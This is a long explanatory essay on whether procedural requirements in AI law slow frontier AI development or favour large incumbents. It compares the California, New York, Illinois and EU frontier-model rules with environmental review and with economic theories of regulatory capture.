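# Does procedural burden slow frontier AI development or entrench incumbents?

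## What procedural burden is, and what AI law requires today

Procedural burden is the money, staff time, delay and legal uncertainty that required reports, reviews, audits and permits impose on an activity. Governments have long used such requirements in road building, medicine and banking, and now apply them to artificial intelligence. The companies most affected are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten such firms in the United States and estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

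People disagree about how these requirements affect AI development. They may slow it, because a laboratory that has to document, test and wait cannot move as fast as one that does not. They may shift it to other jurisdictions, because a company can train its models or base itself where the rules are lighter. They may also concentrate it in the largest firms, which can easily afford a compliance department when a new competitor cannot. All three effects could occur together, or the burden could be too small relative to the cost of a frontier model to change much.

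### Rules about steps and rules about limits

A procedural rule prescribes the steps that someone must take before or while acting. A substantive rule limits the act itself. A ban on training any model with more than a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) would be substantive. A duty to publish a safety report when releasing such a model is procedural, because the company may release the model whatever the report contains.

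New York's main AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, changed from restricting deployment to imposing procedural duties while lawmakers were still negotiating it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text, including the deployment ban, and replaced it with duties to write, publish and report.

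Many regimes combine procedural and substantive requirements at an approval gate, where an activity may not proceed until an authority approves it. In drug regulation, for example, the company must run trials, a procedural requirement, and the regulator refuses drugs that fail a substantive standard of safety and effectiveness. AI law's effect on the speed of frontier development depends heavily on whether it contains such a gate.

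### Environmental review, step by step

Much of the evidence on what procedure does comes from environmental review under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. NEPA applies to a project only if it takes place on federal land or water, needs a federal regulator's approval, or uses federal money (Liscow 2025, *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*). A warehouse or data center on private land, with private funding and no federal permit, is not covered.

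The responsible agency then decides how detailed the study must be. Agencies list the types of project that normally have no significant environmental effect, and a project of a listed type gets a categorical exclusion and needs no further study. If the effects are unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment. Construction can go ahead if the assessment finds no significant impact, but if it finds that significant effects are likely, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed study of the project, plausible alternatives, and the effects of each on people and nature.

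Few projects require an EIS. From 2010 to 2018, agencies completed about 142 final EISs a year, compared with roughly 9,300 environmental assessments a year over a similar period. The projects that require an EIS are the largest, though, so they account for a larger share of investment than of projects.

In the traditional process, the agency publishes a draft environmental impact statement (EIS), takes comments from the public and other agencies, and answers them in a final version. It then issues a record of decision, which states what it chose and why. The process takes more than four years on average.

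NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the law forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Under NEPA, an agency may find that a highway will damage a wetland, record the finding, explain why the road is worth it, and build the road. Other statutes, such as those on clean water and endangered species, may still block the road.

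The Act is enforced through lawsuits. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a case about nuclear plant licensing, a federal appeals court held that agencies must carry out NEPA's procedures to the fullest extent possible. Anyone who can show that a faulty review might harm an interest the statute protects may sue, and the usual complaint is that the review document was not thorough enough. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to agency decisions, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, judges have closely examined the agency's record for ignored factors and flawed reasoning.

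Plaintiffs commonly ask the court to halt construction while the case runs. If they win the case, the court typically blocks the project at least until the agency has corrected its review. The court cannot order the agency to choose a greener alternative, and after correcting the review, the agency may approve the same project again. By then the project may have lost its financing, or the governor who wanted it may have left office, so delay can sometimes stop a project that the plaintiffs could never have had banned.

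The Supreme Court narrowed this route in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it told judges to defer more to agencies on what a review must contain. Liscow finds few specifics in the ruling beyond the facts of that case, and still wants Congress to limit the lawsuits.

Some of the first proposals for governing algorithms deliberately copied environmental review under NEPA. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, proposed that police departments prepare "algorithmic impact statements", modeled on the EIS, before they adopt predictive software. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments that drew on environmental review among other precedents. Under the framework, a public agency would follow NEPA's main steps in order,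 assessing a system before acquiring it, publishing the assessment, taking comments, and giving affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment.

Both proposals, however, concerned government bodies buying software, while today's frontier laws also draw on industry practice. California's legislature says in its statute that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, and that the law makes the practice mandatory. Frontier laws therefore follow NEPA only in part. They leave out outsiders' right to sue, which gave NEPA most of its force.

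### How paperwork comes to matter

A procedural rule can restrain an activity through direct cost, delay, uncertainty, and lawsuits. A developer pays an auditor's fee and the salaries of the staff who answer the auditor's questions. A company with a finished model can lose a month of sales while it waits for a signature. Even before any official acts, a firm that cannot tell whether an updated model counts as a new one may postpone the update to be safe. Neighbors who dislike a highway can sue over a gap in its impact statement, and the government may add sound walls or a park to get them to drop the suit.

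The sizes of these channels can differ enormously under one law. Liscow reports that the direct cost of NEPA paperwork appears to be small, and attributes the damage to delay, litigation and the expensive changes that builders make to avoid litigation. The channels also affect one another. Many agencies study alternatives in their shorter assessments at greater length than the rules require, because a longer document is easier to defend in court. A right to sue therefore lengthens even the reviews that nobody challenges. Estimating the burden of an AI law by adding up compliance hours would measure the channel that mattered least in the environmental case.

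A required step delays a project only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finish date. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in March and needs eight weeks of its own safety testing before release. A report that staff write during those eight weeks costs wages but does not delay the release. A six-week audit that can begin only when the testing ends delays the release by six weeks. Development may still continue at nearly the same pace if the laboratory can start training its next model in the meantime.

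People who think procedure protects incumbents, the firms already established in a market, usually point to fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the firm. A compliance program that costs $2 million a year takes 10% of revenue at a company that earns $20 million and 0.01% at one that earns $20 billion. For the small company, the program is an entry barrier, a cost that newcomers must bear and that established firms have already paid or can spread over more revenue.

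Legislators try to spare smaller companies this burden by setting a threshold, a level of revenue, computing power or project size above which a rule applies. If a rule exempts every company below $500 million in revenue, a company with $20 million pays nothing to comply. But a threshold also gives a firm just below it a reason to stay there, and the strength of that incentive depends on the requirements above the threshold.

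### What frontier developers must do in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union now have laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. All three state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, a standard measure of training compute), and they impose heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

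| Law | Whom it covers | Status | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None, but a filing condition |
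| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None, but a filing condition |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models; extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None, but powers to act after release |

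California's law became the model for others. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models against theft, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When the company deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report with its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

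SB 53's duties are almost entirely off the critical path, so they leave little room for delay. The law requires a transparency report only for deployment, which it defines as making a model available to outsiders for use. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a company may include it in the system card, the technical document that the big laboratories already publish with a new model. No official reads the report first, and no duty holds up the start of a training run.

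The law does contain one provision that can limit what a company releases. A large developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, so a promise in that framework not to release a certain kind of model without certain safeguards is enforceable. But the company may change the framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

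A smaller frontier developer, one that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, has far fewer duties. It must publish a basic transparency report without the risk assessments, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties in the California and New York texts apply only to large developers, so a smaller firm faces no fine under them for failing to publish or report.

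New York's amended law follows California's nearly word for word, including the same ten topics for the framework, so a company that has written a framework for California has done most of the work for New York. The main addition, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people. Although the requirement is worded like a license, the section gives the regulator no ground for refusing a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid share of costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE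 Act* (2026) reported on November 18 that registration had opened and that the attorney general had set up a dedicated enforcement team.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same kind of filing condition from January 2027, but goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. No other state requires this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must see the unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, but not whether a given model is safe to release, and no release has to wait for the audit. The requirement therefore adds little delay, but it is probably the largest fixed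 cost in any of the three state laws.

None of the three laws lets outsiders sue over a defective document, as they can under NEPA. In California and Illinois only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, and New York's text expressly denies any private right of action. SB 53 does let employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but an injunction in such a case protects the employee without delaying the model. Published frameworks could still become evidence in ordinary negligence suits, a risk that is hard to estimate because no such case has tested it.

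European law is broader and carries heavier fines. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are relaxed for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and assess and mitigate the risks. That last duty is the most substantive in any of the four laws, since a provider could document its risks perfectly and still fail to reduce them enough. The act sets no minimum revenue, so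 a young company that trains a large enough model has all of these duties.

Even so, a provider can release a model in Europe without anyone's permission, and the Commission's power comes afterwards. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to the compliance news site ComplianceHub (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

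The act comes closest to requiring approval before sale for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. Suppliers of these "high-risk" systems must complete a conformity assessment before sale, though in most cases they carry it out themselves. After a postponement, the rules take effect in December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the postponement does not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

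All four laws rely on training compute to decide whom they cover, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this a poor choice. They cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It is also unclear whether the count should include computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but leaves those two questions open. Firms near the threshold have an incentive to arrange their accounts to stay under it, which gives regulators an incentive to investigate how they trained their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather use a trait of the company, such as annual spending on AI research. The states' revenue test also uses a company trait, but it would class a laboratory that has raised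 billions and sells nothing as a small developer.

Federal law does not require approval before release either. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets laboratories voluntarily share models with government evaluators and rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A December 2025 order seeks to override state AI laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. Developers preparing for New York's January deadline therefore have to spend money on rules that may not last. They also have to allow for stricter ones, because senior economic advisers to the president have argued that companies should release frontier models only after demonstrating their safety, and one bill now before Congress would require approval before release.

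## The view that procedure slows AI development

No law in force today makes a laboratory wait for permission, yet two groups with opposite hopes for AI expect procedure to slow its development. Some people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction want reviews and forms because they obstruct. Others expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, and fear that the same requirements will delay those benefits. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) describes the policy debate before May 2026 as one between accelerationists, who wanted even very capable models deployed quickly, and "doomers", who wanted extensive testing before release. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued against burdensome AI rules, but he and the most pessimistic doomers largely agree that procedure slows an industry.

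### Wanting the delay

In 2012 Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for AI research like those that oversee university experiments on people, according to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a guide to the debate on LessWrong, a forum devoted partly to AI risk. Those boards would have had to judge projects well. Matthew Lowenstein's *The Regulatory Option*, posted on the same forum in April 2022, proposed an agency that was meant to be slow and could serve that purpose even if it judged projects badly.

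Lowenstein believed that researchers had no reliable way to align advanced AI (to make it pursue the aims people intend) and little time to find one. He compared humanity's position to a put option, a financial contract that is worth more the longer it has to run. If the science could not go faster, he thought, politics might at least delay advanced AI. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He thought regulators were terrible at making consumers, workers and investors better off but excellent at stalling growth. He guessed, without deriving the figure, that in at least 5% of possible futures a sufficiently arbitrary and bloated bureaucracy would permanently halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

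Lowenstein argued that a legislator who only wants to obstruct can welcome vague wording and overcautious officials, whereas one who wants plenty of safe medicine has to draft carefully, since a loose phrase might stop the sale of insulin. He therefore wanted the law's categories to be as broad and ill-defined as possible. He also expected this to help the bill pass, because its sponsors could accept every faction's worries about jobs or discrimination without weighing any of them. To the objection that compliance staff cannot tell dangerous AI from harmless AI, he answered that officials in doubt would block all of it. One critic of the plan unintentionally gave a reason to expect this, noting that the public blames regulators for the harm an approved drug does but hardly ever for the deaths of patients who were waiting for one.

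Lowenstein answered the worry that China would go ahead anyway by arguing that a delay of a few years would be worthwhile if the alternative was extinction, and that governments tend to copy one another's regulation. One reader questioned the second point, doubting that Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had inspired anything similar in the United States. Another replied that California had passed a milder version.

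In another post that year, a user writing under the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug also called for deliberate overregulation. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected AGI in about 13 years. The user complained that people worried about AI were relying entirely on getting a few alignment researchers into the top laboratories and had almost ignored ways to gain time. A year later, the user said they had written the post in an emotional state and now preferred requiring new systems to be reasonably interpretable (so that people can inspect how they work inside) and to pass safety benchmarks. They also wanted an eventual hard cap on training compute, which would fall over time to offset better algorithms. A cap is a substantive rule, so the user had moved from slowing development with paperwork toward limiting it directly.

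Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, made a more measured case that did not depend on bad regulation. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. By Grace's account, the FDA barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed its effect, although no regulator was in the way. Grace also estimated that European data rules and ethics review had added perhaps more than half the effort of running one harmless survey.

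Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that AI could be held back for a long time without a police state or a miserable, stagnant world, which many people doubt. It uses American nuclear power as an example. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. In Heninger's account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its requirements until new plants became uneconomical. No plant begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, and nuclear power settled at about 20% of electricity while the rest of the economy kept growing. People still dispute how much of this the regulator caused, but the country did go without much of a technology it had planned to rely on, without disaster.

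Heninger also thinks that rules in one country can hold back a field everywhere, because most innovation happens in a few cities and a cluster that regulation crushes seldom reappears abroad. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows a design that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran in the 1960s. He concedes that AI is different because researchers can work remotely, finished software is easy to move, and whoever adopts it may gain enormously. But he also points out that only a few companies in the supply chain can do the most advanced work, and that leading models need large, easily tracked amounts of compute. Most of his precedents are pauses of about 50 years, and he admits that there is much less historical evidence about pauses of 1,000 years.

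Several of these precedents are better evidence that restraint in general can slow a technology than that paperwork can. Biological weapons face treaties and a strong taboo, but the Soviet Union signed the treaties and kept its program anyway. Authorities in China arrested a researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos. Nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, are closer to examples of procedural burden.

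Readers of Lowenstein's post also objected that an AI regulator might stop the safety research that needs the extra time. One imagined officials interpreting an exemption for alignment work so narrowly that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, could no longer operate, while DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid for compliance and barely slowed. Another replied that regulators usually step in where a product could harm its users, and that MIRI's research was far from any product. This reader thought that even regulators who focused on trivial issues would be more likely to support safety teams than to hinder them.

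The reply fits the state laws passed later, which exempt anyone who trains below 10²⁶ operations. It fits Lowenstein's plan badly, because he wanted the vaguest categories possible, and a category too vague for DeepMind to escape may be too vague for MIRI as well. The reply also does not cover safety researchers at the large laboratories who need to study the newest models. Lowenstein was willing to accept losses of this kind. He granted that an AI agency might deprive patients of a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and thought this worthwhile if AI was otherwise likely to kill everyone. Readers who do not share that forecast have little reason to want a deliberately bad regulator.

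### Regretting the delay

The opposing camp draws on *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019), in which Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, criticizes the procedures that bind federal agencies, such as public comment periods, White House review and lawsuits. Republicans in Congress were proposing more of them to stop agencies from regulating, and many Democrats opposed the proposals for that reason. Bagley asked why Democrats were not also trying to remove existing procedures. His answer was that lawyers believe procedure makes agencies legitimate and protects them from capture by industry, though he thinks it does much less of either than they suppose. He does not want to abolish procedure, and writes that the right amount depends on trade-offs and that there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect them.

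Writers in the abundance movement, which wants government to make it easier to build things, took up his argument. They include the journalist Ezra Klein and the government-technology reformer Jennifer Pahlka, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

In *From Paralysis to Progress*, Frazier applied the argument to AI in 2025, when the RAISE Act was still a bill and Congress was considering a freeze on state AI laws. He pointed to the bill's proposed audits, Colorado's reporting duties and a Vermont proposal for a new AI agency. Each might look prudent alone, but he urged readers to presume "procedure-induced paralysis", in which their combined weight slows AI development to a crawl. He warned that startups and developers of public-interest tools would abandon projects, move to friendlier places or sell themselves to larger companies. Much of the loss would go unseen, because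 nobody counts products that were never attempted. Frazier did not measure these effects, and few AI laws of this kind had yet taken effect.

His alternative is to regulate outcomes. Government would set clear, measurable goals for safety and fairness and let developers choose how to reach them, under a federal baseline that replaced conflicting state laws. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, also proposes ways to keep rules from piling up. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, and a sunrise clause delays a law until the regulator can enforce it. He wants regular reviews of old rules too, although such reviews have had mixed results. Nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of reviews at 22 agencies found changes to the text 90% of the time.

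Regulating by outcome is hard when the outcome is a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials cannot count such events, so they would have to judge the risk in advance from tests and documents, which would bring back the paperwork. Carpenter (2024), considering whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models, notes that the regulated product is hard to define and that little is known about the possible harms. Both problems would also apply to an outcome rule. The deployment ban that New York's lawmakers passed and then repealed came close to an outcome rule, but its test, an unreasonable risk of critical harm, was hardly the clear, measurable kind Frazier wants.

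### How small requirements add up

Both camps begin their causal argument with the accumulation of procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required an agency making a rule only to announce the proposal, accept comments and briefly explain its decision. Bagley describes how courts in the 1960s and 1970s made agencies disclose their evidence, answer every important comment and start again if the final rule strayed too far from the proposal. President Reagan then gave a White House office the power to hold up major rules, and President Clinton kept that power in place. In the 1990s Congress added a sixty-day wait before major rules take effect. Each addition addressed a particular worry, and there was almost no public pressure to remove any of them. Heninger calls the nuclear version of this process a ratchet.

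About one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so officials write decisions to withstand lawsuits, make weaker ones or avoid the subject. The delay is often longer than the time the extra work takes, because every file needs the attention of the same few overworked managers.

Delay gives opponents leverage even without a lawsuit, because they have more time to lobby and raise money. Frazier notes that homeowners fill local zoning hearings while the people who would live in the proposed housing are absent.

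Uncertainty about approval also makes investors value projects less, even before any official refuses them. Suppose a project costs $600 million today and will be worth $1 billion once it opens. If it could open at once, it would earn $400 million. If it had to wait three years, an investor who discounts future money by 15% a year would value it at about $658 million, which still covers the cost. A one-in-four chance that approval never comes would lower the expected value to about $493 million, and the investor would not fund the project.

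The evidence for this chain is mixed. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades, found that agencies issued many of them fairly quickly, and concluded that procedure had not seriously slowed rulemaking. Bagley objects that the worry is about major rules, that agencies may issue many weak rules in place of a few strong ones, and that a more complicated world should have produced more rules anyway. These are reasonable points, though the last would be hard to disprove with any count. Highway costs provide better support. According to the Niskanen Center, the cost of adding lanes has risen much faster than the cost of labor and materials, while the cost of repaving has not, and adding lanes triggers procedural requirements. New lanes also need land and annoy neighbors, so procedure may not explain the whole gap.

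Applying the argument to AI requires some care, because Bagley's subject is procedure that binds the government. A slow agency delays a power line that needs a permit, but an AI company that needs no permit can carry on while the agency's regulation is delayed. Bagley listed AI among the fast-moving technologies to which a government hampered by procedure would respond too slowly. Some procedure may therefore help frontier developers by delaying efforts to restrain them.

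### What to look for in AI

Some AI requirements have already accumulated, since Illinois added audits to the duties it shares with California and New York. But lawmakers have also eased requirements at least twice, when New York dropped its deployment ban and the European Union postponed its high-risk rules. Companies may now write defensively, as agencies did, because California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less. Opponents have gained little leverage, since the state acts do not let outsiders sue over a faulty document.

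If procedure slows AI development, the time from the end of training to release should lengthen more at developers these laws cover than at developers they exempt. Models should reach Europe later than the United States. Companies just below a threshold should delay larger training runs, and investors should demand better terms from companies above it. These effects should grow as requirements accumulate, so a small effect in the first year would not refute the argument.

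It would count heavily against this view if the gap between covered and exempt developers had not widened after several years of new requirements. The same would be true if covered companies routinely published the required documents on release day without holding back the model, or if legislatures removed requirements about as fast as they added them. Total AI output is a poor test because a supporter can always reply that it would have grown faster without the rules. Knowing what delayed each release would be more useful. Weeks spent waiting for an auditor's signature, rather than for chips, would support the view.

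## The view that procedure favors large firms or sends the work abroad

Some critics of paperwork requirements for AI developers expect the rules to slow the field only a little, with about as much AI built as before but by fewer companies or in other countries. If they are right, the rules would disappoint people who want AI delayed and harm those who want it widely shared.

In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote that large companies have an interest in exaggerating the dangers of AI, because frightened lawmakers might require licenses or burdensome reports that would "pull up the ladder" behind the leading firms. Ng objects mainly to rules on the technology itself. He argued that a powerful electric motor can go into a car or a weapon, and governments regulate the car and the weapon.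 He accepts heavier duties for companies whose products reach many people, partly because those companies can afford them.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar case for startups, which it calls "Little Tech" and in which it invests. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) describes dominant companies that use government to keep competitors out of their markets. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, gives examples in the podcast *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025). He had worked at Meta, where the policy team grew from a dozen or so people to several hundred, while some of the startups he now works with have no general counsel. He says an audit costs these startups more than the auditor's fee, because someone inside has to arrange the meetings, find the documents and explain how the company works.

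Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the argument to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025), quoting Jennifer Pahlka's line that "paperwork favors the powerful". He worries most about each state writing its own rules, and wants Congress to override state laws on frontier models and give the job to federal standards officials.

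### One fixed cost, two companies

A fixed compliance cost of F per year adds F/q to the cost of each unit for a company that sells q units a year, so this addition is largest for the smallest company.

Suppose the rule costs each company a fixed amount, F, of $5 million a year. A large company sells 1 billion units of AI service a year and a small one sells 5 million, both at $10 a unit. Other costs are $8 a unit for the large company and $8.50 for the small one. The rule adds half a cent to the large company's cost per unit and $1 to the small company's. The large company's annual profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion, and the small company's falls from $7.5 million to $2.5 million.

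If F rises to $8 million, the small company loses half a million dollars a year and eventually closes. If all its customers move to the large company, the large company makes an extra $10 million in profit, which more than covers its own compliance costs. Total output stays at 1.005 billion units, but one company now supplies all of it.

The example overstates the smaller firm's disadvantage because F is rarely the same for both firms. A startup with one model and thirty employees gives an auditor less to look at than Meta does. Some costs also rise with output, such as running a safety filter on every request, and those do not favor the larger firm in the same way. Even so, the disadvantage would vanish only if F shrank in proportion to sales, and a minimum legal bill usually prevents that.

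Newcomers also face a sunk cost, meaning money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. If setting up a compliance program costs a one-time $30 million, a company that paid this years ago can ignore it when setting prices today. A newcomer must expect to earn the $30 million back even after its own arrival has pushed prices down. Entry can therefore look unattractive even while established firms make good profits. The size of this effect depends on the newcomer's other costs. The $30 million would add 3% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

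### Why an industry might want rules

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. Many people had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures, and Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article undermined this idea. Stigler reasoned that firms have a stronger incentive to organize than their customers do. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm and cost each customer a few dollars, so the firms hire lobbyists and the customers do not notice.

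Sam Peltzman, another economist in Stigler's tradition, later offered a milder version of the argument that suits AI better. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes it, a rule can make people safer and still favor big firms. For example, proof that a drug is safe and effective is worth having, but large drug companies can pay for it far more easily than small ones.

In Stigler's account, firms want the government to keep rivals out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit without driving anyone out, and even from a measure that raises its own costs, provided that it raises its rivals' costs more. The firm gains if the measure raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. In the example of the two companies with F at $5 million, suppose that small firms supply enough of the market that the price has to rise by 20 cents to keep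 some of them open. The large company then collects an extra $200 million and pays an extra $5 million.

An essay from the R Street Institute applies this to AI. Leadership at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen roughly 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have a motive to burden their competitors, and they have the opportunity because lawmakers depend on them to explain the technology. The essay borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both favored bans on legal liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. In the AI version, the companies are the bootleggers and safety advocates are the Baptists. The investor Marc Andreessen made the same accusation in 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

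### Lobbying, profiting and exclusion are separate claims

People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that large firms lobby for the rules, that large firms profit from them, and that the rules keep small firms out. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

Large AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic supported California's SB 53. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, but at a later hearing he opposed all meaningful regulation, in the judgment of Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, an earlier California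 bill aimed at the largest developers, according to the AI Now Institute. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which compete with several of the signatories' own products, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, though Amodei, its chief executive, said he had never advocated a ban.

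Companies can also capture government to weaken its rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies influence regulation and found that the most common justifications included "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape". Critics of capture can therefore use the same words as companies seeking it.

A firm may profit from a rule it opposed or be hurt by one it requested. In the example, the large company gains from the closure only if the small company's customers come to it. If they download a free Chinese model instead, the large company has spent $8 million without gaining any customers. The small company still closes, so a rule can exclude a competitor without benefiting the incumbent. A firm might also support a mild rule to head off a harsher one, or because its leaders believe the risk is real.

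In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei responded that Anthropic tries to draft proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and he cited the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 as an example. He also said that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. The threshold is good evidence that SB 53 doesn't exclude startups, since those below it are exempt from the main duties, but it is weaker evidence about who profits from the law. A company with $600 million in revenue that spends $5 million on compliance gives up about 0.8% of its revenue. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion a year that summer, so the same expense would take less than 0.01%. If SB 53 protects Anthropic from any competitors, they are companies that have just crossed the threshold.

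Startup investors had asked for a revenue-based threshold. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued that tests based on computing power or training cost catch young companies, which raise large sums because models are expensive. They estimated that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, which makes cost hard to measure. They preferred revenue, but the cutoffs they cited approvingly were far higher than California's, including one of $100 billion. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a fixed threshold based on today's best models will eventually cover smaller firms, as the frontier advances and ordinary models pass the threshold.

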